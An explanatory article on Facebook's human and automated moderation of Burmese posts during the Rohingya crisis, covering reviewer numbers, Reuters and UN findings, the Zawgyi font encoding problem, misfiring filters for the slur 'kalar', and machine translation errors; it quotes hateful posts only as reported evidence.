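# Facebook's automated moderation and translation of Burmese posts in Myanmar

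## How Facebook reviewed Burmese posts, and what Reuters and the UN found in 2018

Facebook used people and software to find, judge and remove posts in Burmese, Myanmar's main language, that broke its rules. This moderation drew international attention in 2017 and 2018, when the Myanmar army drove some 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh while Facebook users were calling for their death. Facebook ran the operation from abroad. It depended on users to report posts, partly because its automated systems had difficulty with Burmese fonts. In 2018, Reuters, a UN Fact-Finding Mission and a consultancy hired by Facebook each examined the results.

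### The Rohingya and the arrival of Facebook

The Rohingya come from Rakhine State in western Myanmar, where they are the majority in the north and Buddhist Rakhine are the majority overall. The country's military rulers left the Rohingya out of their list of 135 "national races", and most Rohingya are now in effect stateless. The *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018), by investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, describes two waves of violence in Rakhine State in 2012, for which a government commission counted 192 dead. A campaign of hatred had been running for months beforehand, through publications, rallies and public statements. Only 1.1 per cent of the population used the internet that year, so most people must have encountered the campaign offline.

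In August 2017, Rohingya militants attacked police posts, and the army responded with "clearance operations" in which soldiers massacred civilians, raped women on a large scale and burned whole villages. The Fact-Finding Mission found enough evidence to justify investigating and prosecuting senior officers for genocide. Myanmar's government denied the allegations.

In 2013 Myanmar's government opened the telephone market to two foreign companies, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, according to Steve Stecklow's Reuters investigation, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). Mobile operators then let customers use Facebook without paying for data. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar's *Report of the detailed findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2018) put mobile broadband subscriptions at 0.02 per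 100 inhabitants in 2011 and 56.30 in 2016. Shopkeepers reportedly offered to set up Facebook accounts for people buying smartphones. The president, the army and the main news outlets released their news on Facebook, which was the only site many people used.

### The path of a reported post

Facebook's Community Standards, its public rules on what users may post, banned violent or dehumanising speech about people on grounds such as race, ethnicity or religion. Enforcement usually began when a user reported a post, which took several steps. The report went into a queue for a content reviewer in another country, often a contractor's employee, who decided whether the post broke the rules. Facebook then sent the user a message with the decision.

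Reporting a post, the first step in reviewing it, was difficult for most people in Myanmar. They could write posts in Burmese, but until 2015 the interface, including the steps for reporting, was in English, which most of them do not speak. Volunteers helped Facebook translate it, and in November 2015 the company added an illustrated Burmese version of the Community Standards. In *Update on Myanmar* (2018), published that August, Facebook acknowledged that the rate of reports in Burmese was still low and blamed its reporting tools, the display of fonts and users' unfamiliarity with its policies.

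Former reviewers told Reuters that they did not search for hate speech themselves but worked through a giant queue, mostly of posts that users had reported. As a rule, nobody at Facebook looked at a Burmese post unless a user reported it, so a low rate of reports let hate speech go unnoticed. A page full of threats would have drawn no reports if its followers enjoyed them.

Former reviewers of Southeast Asian content recalled each judging 1,000 or more items a day, although the number had since come down. Over an eight-hour shift, that leaves less than half a minute per item, and some said they had only a few seconds. They also said they were trained to err on the side of leaving content up. Facebook replied that it set no quota and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

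Some reviewers could not read the posts. Facebook had outsourced much of its Asian reviewing to the consulting firm Accenture, under the code name "Project Honey Badger". The project's first office, in Manila, at first had no Burmese speakers, and its staff reviewed Myanmar content in English. One of them said that when they found suspected hate speech in an unfamiliar language, "we would say, 'I don't know the language'", and Facebook, the client, had to solve it.

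Knowing Burmese was not always enough to judge a post, as the word *kalar* shows. Burmese speakers commonly apply it to people of South Asian descent. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar noted that some defend it as harmless, but that people often use it as a racist slur for dark skin or foreign ancestry, and that soldiers used it while beating and raping Rohingya. In *Hard Questions* (2017), Facebook said its policy was to remove the word when it attacked a person or group and otherwise leave it alone, but admitted that it had had trouble enforcing this. It had begun to remove posts containing *kalar* and suspend the people who wrote them, though the word also appears in the names of foods, such as *kalar pae*, a kind of lentil. According to WIRED's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*, angry users blamed the policy on the local technologists who had been helping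 the company find dangerous posts. Besides removing harmless uses of the word, Facebook missed hateful ones. Reuters found posts from 2013 and 2017 that used *kalar* in open calls for extermination and were still online in August 2018.

A report could also fail for reasons unrelated to language. One post in Rakhine State, shared 229 times, included a photo of an aid worker and called him "a traitor to the nation". A member of a private Facebook group where Myanmar activists discussed such cases with company staff reported it as harassment of an individual. Facebook replied that it had reviewed the photo for hate speech or symbols and found no violation. Activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained that the user had reported the photo but not the comment above it, which contained the accusation. If the reviewer judged only the photo, fluency in Burmese would have made no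 difference. The fault lay in how the reporting system separated photos from the comments above them, which ordinary users could not have been expected to know. Facebook eventually took the post down.

### How many reviewers there were

Reuters pieced together the size of the operation from staff messages in that private group and from people who knew the outsourced project.

| Date | Reviewers of Burmese content | Active users in Myanmar |
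|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 Burmese speaker, a contractor in Dublin | no figure |
| Early 2015 | 2 Burmese speakers | no figure |
| Later in 2015 | about 4 Burmese speakers, in Manila and Dublin | 7.3 million |
| June 2018 | about 60 people at Project Honey Badger, by then in Kuala Lumpur | 18 million |

That is roughly 1.8 million users per reviewer in 2015 and 300,000 in 2018. A former employee counted three more full-time Burmese speakers at Facebook's own office in Dublin in April 2018, which hardly changes the ratio. The improvement was large, but most of it came after 2015, when four people covered a country with a recent history of religious riots. In 2018 Facebook still had no employees in Myanmar.

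The 60 reviewers were few compared with the roughly 1,200 moderators Facebook had in Germany, where the law demands close attention to hate speech. Jes Petersen, the chief executive of Phandeeyar, a technology hub in Yangon, calculated for The New York Times' *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here’s His Apology* that Myanmar would need around 800 to match the German ratio. A Facebook official would not tell Reuters how many Burmese speakers the company had worldwide, calling the number "impossible to know", but said it was not enough. Headcounts are also a weak measure because they don't show how quickly the reviewers answered or how often they were right, and Facebook published neither figure for Myanmar.

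### Warnings from 2013 to 2018

In November 2013, Aela Callan, an Australian documentary maker studying at Stanford, met Elliott Schrage, Facebook's vice president of communications and public policy, to tell him about hate speech and false reports in Myanmar. Schrage referred her to internet.org, Facebook's project for bringing the internet to developing countries, and to two other officials. Callan said none of them could deal with the actual problem.

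In a series of calls in 2014, the researcher Matt Schissler reported content to Facebook staff, including a Burmese page whose title promised genocide against all Muslims. The company removed that page. That July, a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men died in riots in Mandalay. The government briefly blocked Facebook, then arranged through a consultant, Chris Tun, to email cases to the company. Tun soon found that the company could not handle Burmese text. "We had to translate it into English for them," he told Reuters.

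Schissler spoke at Facebook's headquarters in March 2015. Two months later David Madden, the entrepreneur who had founded Phandeeyar, also gave a talk there. He showed about a dozen staff a picture of Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's most prominent Buddhist politician, that had been doctored to show her in a Muslim headscarf. These accounts come mostly from the people who gave the warnings, who have some interest in having been right. But emails support Callan's story, and Facebook did not contest the general point. Mia Garlick, its director of policy for Asia Pacific, told Reuters that the company had been "too slow to respond" to civil society and academics.

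By 2017 local organisations were doing some of the moderation. That September two chain messages spread on Messenger, Facebook's private messaging service. One told Buddhists that Muslims were preparing violence for 11 September, and the other told Muslims the same about Buddhists. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, later credited the company's systems with detecting the messages. Six Myanmar groups replied in an open letter on 5 April 2018. "We believe your system, in this case, was us," they wrote, "and we were far from systematic" (Myanmar civil society organizations, 2018).

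According to the groups, the messages had been circulating for three days when they emailed Facebook on Saturday 9 September, and for more than four days when the matter reached Zuckerberg. Messenger, at least in Myanmar, had no function for reporting a message. The groups knew of no Burmese-speaking Facebook employee they could contact, and they got through because one of them spoke confident English and had connections to senior staff. They linked the messages to at least three violent incidents, though not to any bloodshed. They also asked why Facebook's engineers could not find copies of a post once somebody had identified the original as hateful.

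Zuckerberg apologised by email for having understated the groups' role. He wrote that Facebook was improving reporting in Messenger, had added dozens more Burmese reviewers and was building artificial intelligence to find abusive posts before users flagged them. In a reply that The New York Times printed, the groups complained that he had listed inputs when they cared about performance. They asked how many reports Facebook received from Myanmar, what share ended in removal and how many took longer than 48 hours to review. Their own monitoring suggested that Facebook reviewed most reported posts shortly after 48 hours, a long delay for a rumour about a specific date.

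### The Reuters sample

On 15 August 2018, Reuters published a report, labelled "Hatebook", that drew on more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims in Myanmar. Reuters had collected them with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, law school. All of them were still on Facebook the week before publication, and almost all were in Burmese.

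Reuters found posts in which users called Muslims dogs, maggots and rapists, and urged others to shoot them or feed them to pigs. Some of the images were pornographic, which Facebook banned regardless of the target. In December 2013, one user wrote under a restaurant's advertisement for Rohingya-style food that people should fight the Rohingya as Hitler fought the Jews, and the comment was still online when Reuters found it. The oldest posts had been up for six years. Eleven days after Zuckerberg promised the US Senate more Burmese reviewers, a commenter proposed burning a boatload of refugees. Reuters also tried Facebook's separate translation tool, which turned a call to kill every *kalar* in Myanmar into a sentence about a rainbow.

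Reuters showed some of these posts to Facebook, which removed them and said they all broke its policies. Facebook did not argue that its rules allowed the posts or that Reuters had misread the Burmese.

The sample can't show how common such posts were, because it consists of examples that people searched for, with no count of the Burmese posts they searched through. It also can't show recall, the share of all rule-breaking content that Facebook's system found. Reuters noticed that Facebook removed some items while the reporters were compiling them and that the vast majority stayed up, but the collection could not include posts that Facebook had already deleted. The system could have caught half of the hate speech or almost none of it, and the reporters could still have found a thousand posts. It is also unclear how many of the thousand anyone had ever reported. The remedy for posts that nobody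 reported, where the failure came before review, would differ from the remedy for posts that a reviewer saw and allowed.

### The Fact-Finding Mission's report and its own test

The UN investigators reported one post to Facebook themselves. It was about a human rights defender who was allegedly cooperating with the investigators, and it called him a "national traitor" and stressed that he was Muslim. Users shared or re-posted it more than 1,000 times. Commenters called him an animal and told one another to find and kill him.

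The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported the post through the ordinary channel four times, and each time Facebook replied that it did not go against the Community Standards. The investigators also wrote to an official Facebook email address and got no reply. They got the post removed several weeks later, and only through a contact inside the company. Months afterwards they found at least 16 re-posts still circulating. The Myanmar groups had complained about this same failure to trace copies. Meanwhile, the man received death threats, and people who knew him told him they had seen his photograph on Facebook.

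One hurried reviewer is unlikely to explain four identical verdicts, but the investigators did not learn who had judged the post or why. The reviewers may have lacked the language or context to understand what "traitor" meant for a Muslim activist in Myanmar in those months. Or they may have looked only at the post, when the comments under it contained the explicit calls for murder, much as in the aid worker's case. The Mission wrote that it had seen many similar campaigns against activists and journalists, but it tested the reporting channel in detail only on this post, so the test cannot show how often the channel failed.

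In their main report of September 2018, the UN investigators concluded that Facebook's response overall had been "slow and ineffective", though "improved in recent months". From April 2018 they had seen Facebook remove hate speech faster, including after their own alerts, and by June the company had told them that users could now report content in Messenger.

The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar had "no doubt" that hate speech, including on Facebook, had significantly raised tension and made people more receptive to calls for violence. It did not say how much violence Facebook posts had caused, and wrote that this needed an independent and thorough examination. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar. Without such figures, nobody outside the company could judge whether its response was adequate, and the Reuters sample is limited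 for the same reason.

### The army's pages

Part of the evidence on who was spreading the material was published in March 2024, in *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook*. This report by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that prepares case files on serious international crimes, analysed 43 pages linked to the Myanmar military as they stood between July and December 2017. Facebook had removed these and other military-linked pages in August 2018 and kept their data.

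The analysts found thousands of posts that met their definition of hate speech. Many of the 43 pages had the same creators, administrators or editors, and the people behind different pages often posted from the same internet addresses. Identical material appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes. The analysts concluded from this that the pages formed a single network with clear ties to the military, and that the army was promoting hatred of the Rohingya during the clearance operations.

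Reviewers in Kuala Lumpur judged reported posts one at a time, so they could hardly have discovered that a page shared its administrator with forty others. Facebook had that information. When it finally acted, it removed 37 of the 43 pages for concealing who was behind them, and the other six because it considered that they had engaged in human rights violations.

The analysis is strong evidence about authorship and coordination, but it establishes much less about whether the posts caused violence. The analysts chose pages that Facebook had already taken down, so their count does not show what share of the hatred on the platform came from the army. Posts that appeared during the killings did not necessarily prompt any particular killing, and soldiers already under orders may have acted without them. The published summary also does not show whether users had reported these posts in 2017 or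 what reviewers decided about any that were reported, so it does not establish how many of them better reviewing would have stopped. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar wrote the analysis for prosecutors and judges, and cannot try anyone itself (*Bulletin Issue 10*, 2024).

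## Automated detection of Burmese text and the Zawgyi font problem

Few people in Myanmar reported posts, so Facebook needed software that could find hate speech without a report. Such software can work in two ways. Word matching flags any post that contains a word or phrase from a banned list. Engineers train a classifier on posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. The classifier learns which pieces of text occur more often in the hateful posts, then gives every new post a score. If the score is high enough, Facebook can remove the post or send it to a content reviewer.

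Both methods process code points, the numbers a computer uses to store characters, rather than the shapes on the screen. The distinction hardly matters for English, because almost every device stores the letter "k" as the same number. In Myanmar, two phones could show the same word but store it as different numbers because of Zawgyi, the font on most of the country's phones.

### How Zawgyi reuses Unicode's code points

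Unicode is the international standard that assigns a number, called a code point, to each character of the world's scripts. Its main block for the Myanmar script has 160 code points, written in base 16 as U+1000 to U+109F. Burmese needs about 80 of them, according to *Fixing Burmese*, a conference talk about Google's work on the problem (Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, 2018). The others serve languages that share the script, such as Shan, Mon and Karen, but the Zawgyi font uses the whole block for Burmese.

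Zawgyi needs many code points because Burmese consonants carry signs above, below and around them, and each sign changes shape to fit its consonant. Unicode has one code point for each sign and relies on the font to draw the right shape, which early versions of Windows could not do for Burmese. According to Frontier Myanmar's *Battle of the fonts*, the developer Ngwe Tun worked around this by giving every variant of a sign its own code point, and users picked the one that fitted. Zawgyi, which appeared in 2006, works the same way. It has eight code points for the "r" sign that wraps around a consonant and three for the dot below. A word with both signs, such as *myo* ("town"), therefore has 24 possible spellings in Zawgyi, though most look slightly wrong.

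Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate* (2019) traces Zawgyi's success to the years of international sanctions, when Windows had no Burmese support and the free font was the easiest solution. Phone shops later installed it on new phones. By 2011, when Windows and Mac computers fully supported Burmese, anyone who switched to Unicode would have seen most other people's messages as gibberish.

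The word "Myanmar" (မြန်မာ) shows the difference:

| Encoding | Code points, in the order stored |
|---|---|
| Unicode | U+1019 U+103C U+1014 U+103A U+1019 U+102C |
| Zawgyi | U+103B U+1019 U+1014 U+1039 U+1019 U+102C |

The letters *m* (U+1019) and *n* (U+1014) and the long *a* (U+102C) have the same numbers in Unicode and Zawgyi. The "r" sign has a different number and position in each. Unicode stores it after the *m* it belongs to, while Zawgyi stores it before the *m* because it starts to the left of that letter on the page. The sign that silences the vowel after *n* is U+103A in Unicode and U+1039 in Zawgyi.

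The conversion rules in the Unicode Consortium's *Zawgyi_my.txt* confirm the example. They first replace U+103B with U+103C and U+1039 with U+103A, then move the "r" sign behind its consonant, which gives the Unicode spelling. Both of the replaced codes have other meanings in Unicode, where U+103B is a "y" sign and U+1039 puts the next consonant under the previous one. A Unicode phone therefore shows Zawgyi text as the wrong characters in the wrong places. The stored text has no marker showing which encoding the writer used.

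### Word lists, search and training data

A word list that contains only the Unicode spelling of "Myanmar" will miss every post that has the word in Zawgyi. Search engines had the same problem. Carr and colleagues showed that in mid-2017, a Google search for the country's full name found about 3 million results when typed in Unicode and about 100,000 when typed in Zawgyi. Yet 78.7 per cent of Burmese queries were clearly in Zawgyi, the encoding that found fewer results, and only 0.9 per cent were clearly in Unicode.

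The encoding problem first affects a classifier during training. If the training posts mix both encodings, one word appears as several unrelated strings, and the program has to learn each separately from fewer examples. Facebook had few examples to spare. Milko and Hammond interviewed the company in May 2018 for *Facebook reveals AI weaknesses on hate speech* and found general agreement that it needed Burmese speakers to train its software and had far too few.

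Software could still analyze posts written in Zawgyi. Most Burmese posts were in Zawgyi, so a classifier trained on enough of them could have learned the common spellings. Facebook could also have put Zawgyi spellings on a word list.

The Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Myanmar* notes that some strings are identical in Zawgyi and Unicode, so they need no conversion. *Kalar*, the slur that recurs in the posts Reuters collected, is one of them. Its Burmese spelling, ကုလား, is U+1000 U+102F U+101C U+102C U+1038, and none of the conversion rules changes any part of it. A search for those five code points would have found the word in posts from nearly any phone, though it could have missed unusual spellings that used U+1033, Zawgyi's second code point for the "u" sign. So if Facebook was searching for the word, the font cannot explain why posts with *kalar* in open calls for extermination stayed online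 for years.

Other words in the same posts are encoded differently in Zawgyi and Unicode. The verb သတ် ("to kill") ends in the vowel-silencing sign, which has a different code point in each encoding. "Kill" near *kalar* is a much better sign of a threat than *kalar* alone, but software that looked for this combination would have needed both spellings of "kill".

### Detecting the encoding

*Integrating autoconversion* (LaGrow and Pruzan, 2019), published on Facebook's engineering site on 26 September 2019, describes the company's three-step fix for the Zawgyi font problem. Facebook estimates which encoding the writer used, works out which font the reader's phone has, and converts the text if the two don't match. For its classifiers, Facebook needs only the first and last steps, because it always converts their input to Unicode.

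The first part is the hardest, because both encodings use the same numbers. Facebook adopted the method of Google's *Myanmar Tools* (2017), a free software library. The library's detector looks at transitions, meaning each step from one code point to the next, including the step into the first character and the step out of the last. Some transitions are common in Unicode text and rare in Zawgyi, and others the reverse. The training data gives the probability of each transition in each encoding. The detector takes the logarithm of the Unicode probability, subtracts the logarithm of the Zawgyi probability, and adds up the results for the whole text:

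score = sum of [ln P(transition in Unicode) − ln P(transition in Zawgyi)]

probability of Zawgyi = 1 / (1 + e^score)

A positive score means the text is more likely to be Unicode, a negative score means it is more likely to be Zawgyi, and a score of zero gives each a probability of one half. The formula assumes that the text is in one of the two encodings and that both were equally likely beforehand.

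In one example from Carr and colleagues, a text scored −24.0, which puts the odds at about 27 billion to one in favour of Zawgyi. Another scored +10.7, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 43,000 that it was Zawgyi. The accuracy of these model estimates depends on how closely the text resembles the training data. LaGrow and Pruzan wrote that Facebook trained its version on public Facebook posts because people write more briefly there than on websites, with more slang and typing errors.

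Short comments are harder to classify because they have fewer transitions. If every transition in a text is twice as likely in Zawgyi as in Unicode, the odds after ten transitions are 1,024 to 1, and the probability of Zawgyi is 99.9 per cent. After three transitions, the odds are only 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. For automatic conversion, Google recommends a threshold of 95 per cent, at which the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 per cent of Unicode texts. The comment with three transitions would fall below this threshold and stay unconverted. A lower threshold would catch it but would also damage more text that was already in Unicode.

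Many ambiguous texts cause no problem because conversion would not meaningfully change them. Google's detector was uncertain about 20.5 per cent of search queries in mid-2017, but conversion would have changed only about 3 per cent of all queries in a way that mattered, and for those Google could search for both versions. The word *kalar* on its own, for example, is ambiguous, but the converter leaves it unchanged.

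### Detecting the phone's font and converting the text

To show a post correctly, Facebook also has to know which font the reader's phone uses. Its app measures the width of a short test string whose code points merge into a single character in one encoding and stand side by side in the other. The letter *k*, then U+1039, then another *k* would serve as such a test. A Unicode font stacks the second letter under the first, while Zawgyi draws the two letters in a row, roughly twice as wide. The phone sends the result to Facebook's servers with its requests for posts.

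If a post's encoding does not match the phone's, the server converts the text before sending it. Facebook had to build this conversion separately for posts, comments, user names, video subtitles and private messages, because no single channel carries all of them. Notifications were harder because the server sends them without a request from the phone, so it cannot check the font at that moment.

If the detector misidentifies Unicode text as Zawgyi, conversion garbles it. The conversion rules turn a correct Unicode "Myanmar" into U+1019 U+103D U+1014 U+103B U+1019 U+102C, roughly "mwanyama". Text in minority languages is especially likely to be misidentified. Zawgyi has no room for these languages, so people write them in Unicode, with code points that are rare in Burmese and that Zawgyi uses for something else. Google's earlier detector, which relied on handwritten rules, misidentified Mon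 and Shan pages as Zawgyi and garbled them. LaGrow and Pruzan wrote that Facebook had also used a library of handwritten rules before it adopted Google's library, and called the change "a major upgrade". They did not report how often either library made mistakes on Facebook posts.

### What Facebook admitted, and when

A Facebook official acknowledged to Reuters for its August 2018 investigation that the company's systems had difficulty interpreting Burmese script because of the way fonts were often rendered on screens, which made slurs and other hate speech hard to identify. This is Reuters' paraphrase, and it is slightly inaccurate because detection software does not work from what appears on screens. The official was most likely referring to Zawgyi, though the article does not name it.

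Facebook did mention Zawgyi the next day, but as an obstacle to reporting. It wrote that more than 90 per cent of phones in Myanmar used the font, and that their owners could not properly read help pages and other text in Unicode. Zawgyi may therefore have weakened moderation in two ways, by causing the software to misread text and by making the reporting tools illegible to the people who were supposed to report what the software missed.

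Facebook did not explain the effect on detection in any detail until September 2019, in *Integrating autoconversion*. According to that paper, the multiple code points made it hard to train classifiers, and "about a year ago" the company had begun to convert all content to Unicode before running its classifiers on it. That puts the change in about autumn 2018, more than a year after the army's clearance operations began. It is unclear whether Facebook had previously used the older library to convert some text for its classifiers or only for display.

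Facebook has admitted that Zawgyi made automatic detection harder, and the code points show why, but neither establishes that a particular post stayed up because of its encoding. Facebook has not published how many posts its software missed for this reason, or a comparison of its classifiers before and after the conversion. The share of removed content that Facebook found without a user report had risen sharply by mid-2018, before the conversion, which suggests that Zawgyi was not the main obstacle to detection. This evidence is weak because the company credited the rise to staff as well as software.

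### Harmless posts removed over the word *kalar*

In May 2017 Facebook made the opposite mistake. Dozens of users said it had temporarily barred them after they posted the word *kalar*, according to *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*, an AFP report published by Frontier Myanmar. One of them, Yarzar Soe-Oo, had joked about eating bean soup (*kalar pal hin*) while sitting on a chair (*kalar htaing*). Another, Aung Kaung Myat, could not post for 24 hours because he had written that Facebook was deleting posts with the word.

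Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) included screenshots of removed posts. One read, "So if you are a doctor, do you cure people?" In Burmese, *ku* means "cure" and *la* turns a sentence into a question. Together they are written with the same five code points as the slur *kalar*. Facebook admitted it had trouble with the word, which it attributed mainly to the difficulty of understanding context.

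Converting every post to Unicode would have saved none of these posts, because their code points were already correct. The mistake was to treat those code points as sufficient evidence of hatred. This mistake is easy to make in Burmese because writers do not put spaces between words, as *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a study of Burmese hate speech classifiers, explains. An English filter can look for a whole word between two spaces, but a Burmese filter has to work out where words begin and end, or it will find *kalar* inside the word for "chair". A list of exceptions could protect the words for "chair" and "lentils", but only the rest of the sentence can distinguish "do you cure?" from the slur.

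Users assumed that a program was deleting the posts. One suggested that Facebook was using a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, and should have made it check the surrounding words. The doctor joke supports this assumption, since a Burmese reader is unlikely to have taken it for an insult. But a reviewer who knew no Burmese and was looking for a particular string could have made the same mistake, and Facebook had such reviewers. In *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*, Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon put similar complaints to the company in late 2018. A spokesperson answered that automation only flagged possible violations, which people then reviewed.

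By then, wrongful removals were a concern again. That October, Facebook had taken down the Myanmar Pressphoto Agency's page for nearly ten hours after the agency posted news photos of a rally by Wirathu, an anti-Muslim monk whom Facebook had banned. Victoire Rio, who led the Myanmar Tech Accountability Network, told the reporters that moderation errors had visibly increased in the third quarter of 2018, but she gave no count.

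### Myanmar's move to Unicode

Facebook's converter worked around Zawgyi, while Myanmar's government set out to replace it with Unicode. Government ministries had switched by April 2019, and the government told phone importers to bring in only Unicode phones, according to Coconuts' *Move aside, Zawgyi, Unicode is in town*. Aung San Suu Kyi, by then the country's de facto leader, opened the national migration at a ceremony on 1 October 2019 (Myanmar Digital News, 2019). Mobile operators and news media were to switch the same day.

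About 90 per cent of users were still on Zawgyi shortly before the switch to Unicode, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode*. The information ministry's instruction to adopt Unicode reached the magazine in an email written in Zawgyi. A Facebook spokesperson told the magazine that having all posts in Unicode would have "a big impact" on how much harmful content the company's tools could find. This is a little surprising, because Facebook had by its own account been converting everything to Unicode for its classifiers for about a year. Either the conversion was missing a lot, perhaps in short comments, or the spokesperson was overstating the migration's benefit.

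The change was slow. A month later, only some people had switched, and an app developer expected the process to take two years (*Myanmar switch to unicode to take two years app developer*). Researchers who collect text from the web were still dealing with Zawgyi well after that. A large fraction of the Myanmar-script text in *MADLAD-400* (2023), a Google dataset in hundreds of languages, had to be converted. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) describes the split between Zawgyi and Unicode users as recent history and credits Google's library and Facebook's converter with helping to end it, but warns that some Burmese text online is still not in Unicode. An unknown share of that text comes from old posts, so such datasets are a poor guide to what people type now.

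As Zawgyi declined, the converter became a nuisance to some users. In February 2025, a Karen literature and technology group began a month-long campaign to have Facebook switch it off because it interfered with writing and reading Karen, according to the Karen news outlet KIC News (2025). Saw Aung Myin (2025) wrote in a July petition update that automatic conversion on Facebook and Messenger had stopped, following an announcement in June. The update concerns only the text that users see, and the petitioners had no information on whether Facebook still converts Zawgyi posts before its classifiers process them.

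## Machine translation from Burmese and its errors

Font conversion made posts legible to more people in Myanmar, and by August 2018 Facebook also offered automatic translation for readers who knew no Burmese. Some Facebook staff also needed posts in English, and the translation could affect the outcome of a dispute over a removed post. The best-known error came from the translation feature for ordinary readers.

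### The "rainbow" post

In August 2017, the month the army's clearance operations began, a Facebook user wrote in Burmese, "Kill all the kalars that you see in Myanmar", and added that none of them should be left alive. When Reuters ran the post through Facebook's new translation feature a year later, the result was "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

The translation kept the country's name and a negative "should", but omitted the call for killing and the people it targeted. An English speaker who relied on it would have had no reason to report the post.

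Facebook replied that its translation team was working on accuracy and that it used a different system to detect hate speech. The mistranslation is therefore not evidence that the detection system made the same error. Facebook did not say whether that system had flagged the post.

On 28 August 2018, thirteen days after the investigation appeared, Facebook switched the feature off. A spokeswoman told Reuters that the article and feedback from users had "prompted us to do this", and that the feature would stay off in Myanmar until the translations improved. Facebook had also struggled with translation into Burmese. In the Burmese version of its enforcement guidelines, published that April, a sentence about keeping abuse off the service became "we take our role seriously by abusing our services". Reuters did not report whether a person or a program had translated the guidelines.

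### How a translation program learns

A translation program learns from pairs, each made up of a sentence and a person's translation of it. The kind that Facebook's researchers described in 2019 is a neural network that builds the English sentence piece by piece, each time estimating what should come next. If the pieces are whole words, the probability of a translation is the product of these estimates:

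P(English | Burmese) = P(word 1 | Burmese) × P(word 2 | Burmese, word 1) × P(word 3 | Burmese, words 1 and 2) × …

Training adjusts the network so that the translations people wrote become more probable.

Each estimate depends on the Burmese sentence and on the English words already chosen. With few sentence pairs to learn from, the program learns to write English much better than it learns what the Burmese means, because common English patterns recur in thousands of pairs, while a particular Burmese word may appear once or never. When the program encounters an unfamiliar word, it still has to produce an English one. It tends to choose a word that makes the sentence look normal, and the reader gets no warning that the word is a guess.

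Koehn and Knowles described this weakness in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), finding that such programs became unreliable with little training data or unusual input. According to a summary of their results in *Part of Speech and Universal Dependency effects on English Arabic Machine Translation* (2021), programs translating text on subjects outside their training could "completely sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency", where adequacy means how much of the original meaning survives.

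### Why Burmese posts are hard to translate

The best account of the difficulties comes from Facebook's own researchers, who entered a Burmese-English translation competition in 2019. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the organisers supplied 18,088 sentence pairs from news articles and 204,539 from news, textbooks and other sources. The researchers found about 100,000 more, mostly from Bible translations and the rest from sources such as software menus, but adding them hardly improved the results.

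The larger set of pairs had very little spacing, as is normal in Burmese. Chen and colleagues tried several programs for splitting the text into words but got their best results without any of them. Instead, they used software to build a vocabulary of 10,000 frequently recurring pieces of Burmese and English text, which need not be whole words.

To deal with Zawgyi, they ran the Burmese text they had collected from the web through Google's detector and converted each document it identified as Zawgyi. Converting whole documents is risky for Burmese because, as Facebook noted in 2019, people in Myanmar often wrote the same message in both encodings in one post. Converting the whole post would garble the Unicode version.

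Informal spelling adds to the problem. In *BURMESE-SAN*, a set of tests for language models, Aung, Montalan and colleagues (2026) list the errors they had to correct in Burmese text. Some writers spell a word as it sounds, type its characters in the wrong order, or use the digit 6 in place of the syllable that means "six". Written and spoken Burmese also differ in vocabulary and grammar, so training a program on news and textbooks gives it few examples of the language people use in comments.

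The training data also covers little of what Burmese speakers talk about. In *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation* (2019), Shen, Chen and colleagues compared the topics of texts written in different languages, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (matching topics). Social media posts in German and English scored 0.81, and posts in Nepali and English 0.64. The researchers could not calculate a score for Burmese because they had no translated sentences that originated in Myanmar. All 18,088 news pairs came from English articles. These pairs could give a program many examples of sentences about elections and football but none of *kalar* used as a slur.

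Chen and colleagues made up for the shortage of sentence pairs by creating artificial ones. They had one program translate English news into Burmese and trained another on the results to translate from Burmese to English, a method called back-translation. They also trained programs on machine translations of Burmese web text. By the last round, they were using 79 million English sentences and 28 million lines of Burmese.

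They then had the program propose 50 translations of each sentence and ranked them by a combined score:

score = log P(English | Burmese) + λ₁ log P(Burmese | English) + λ₂ log P(English)

The first term is the ordinary translation estimate. The second measures how likely the English is to produce the original Burmese when translated back, and the third measures how natural the English is. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. A sentence about a rainbow might score high on the third term but should score low on the second if the original was about killing people.

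Facebook's entry won. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the wording matches a human translation, it scored 38.6 from Burmese to English, against 30.2 for the runner-up. Without the additional text it scored 26.8. Professional translators gave 48 per cent of its English sentences full marks for conveying the important information, so about half lost some of it. The test was fairly easy, since its Burmese sentences were translations of English news and much of the additional text was English news too. Chen and colleagues attributed most of the improvement from the additional text to this match. Burmese Facebook posts would not have matched the news text in this way.

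Nobody has published an analysis showing which of these problems produced the "rainbow" sentence. The 2019 papers describe research systems, and Facebook has not said what data it used to train the 2018 feature. The program translated "Myanmar" correctly, although the word has different code points in Zawgyi and Unicode, which is slight evidence that it did not misread the encoding of the whole post. But it could also have guessed the country's name, which must be very common in Burmese training data.

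### The feature's return and the Xi Jinping error

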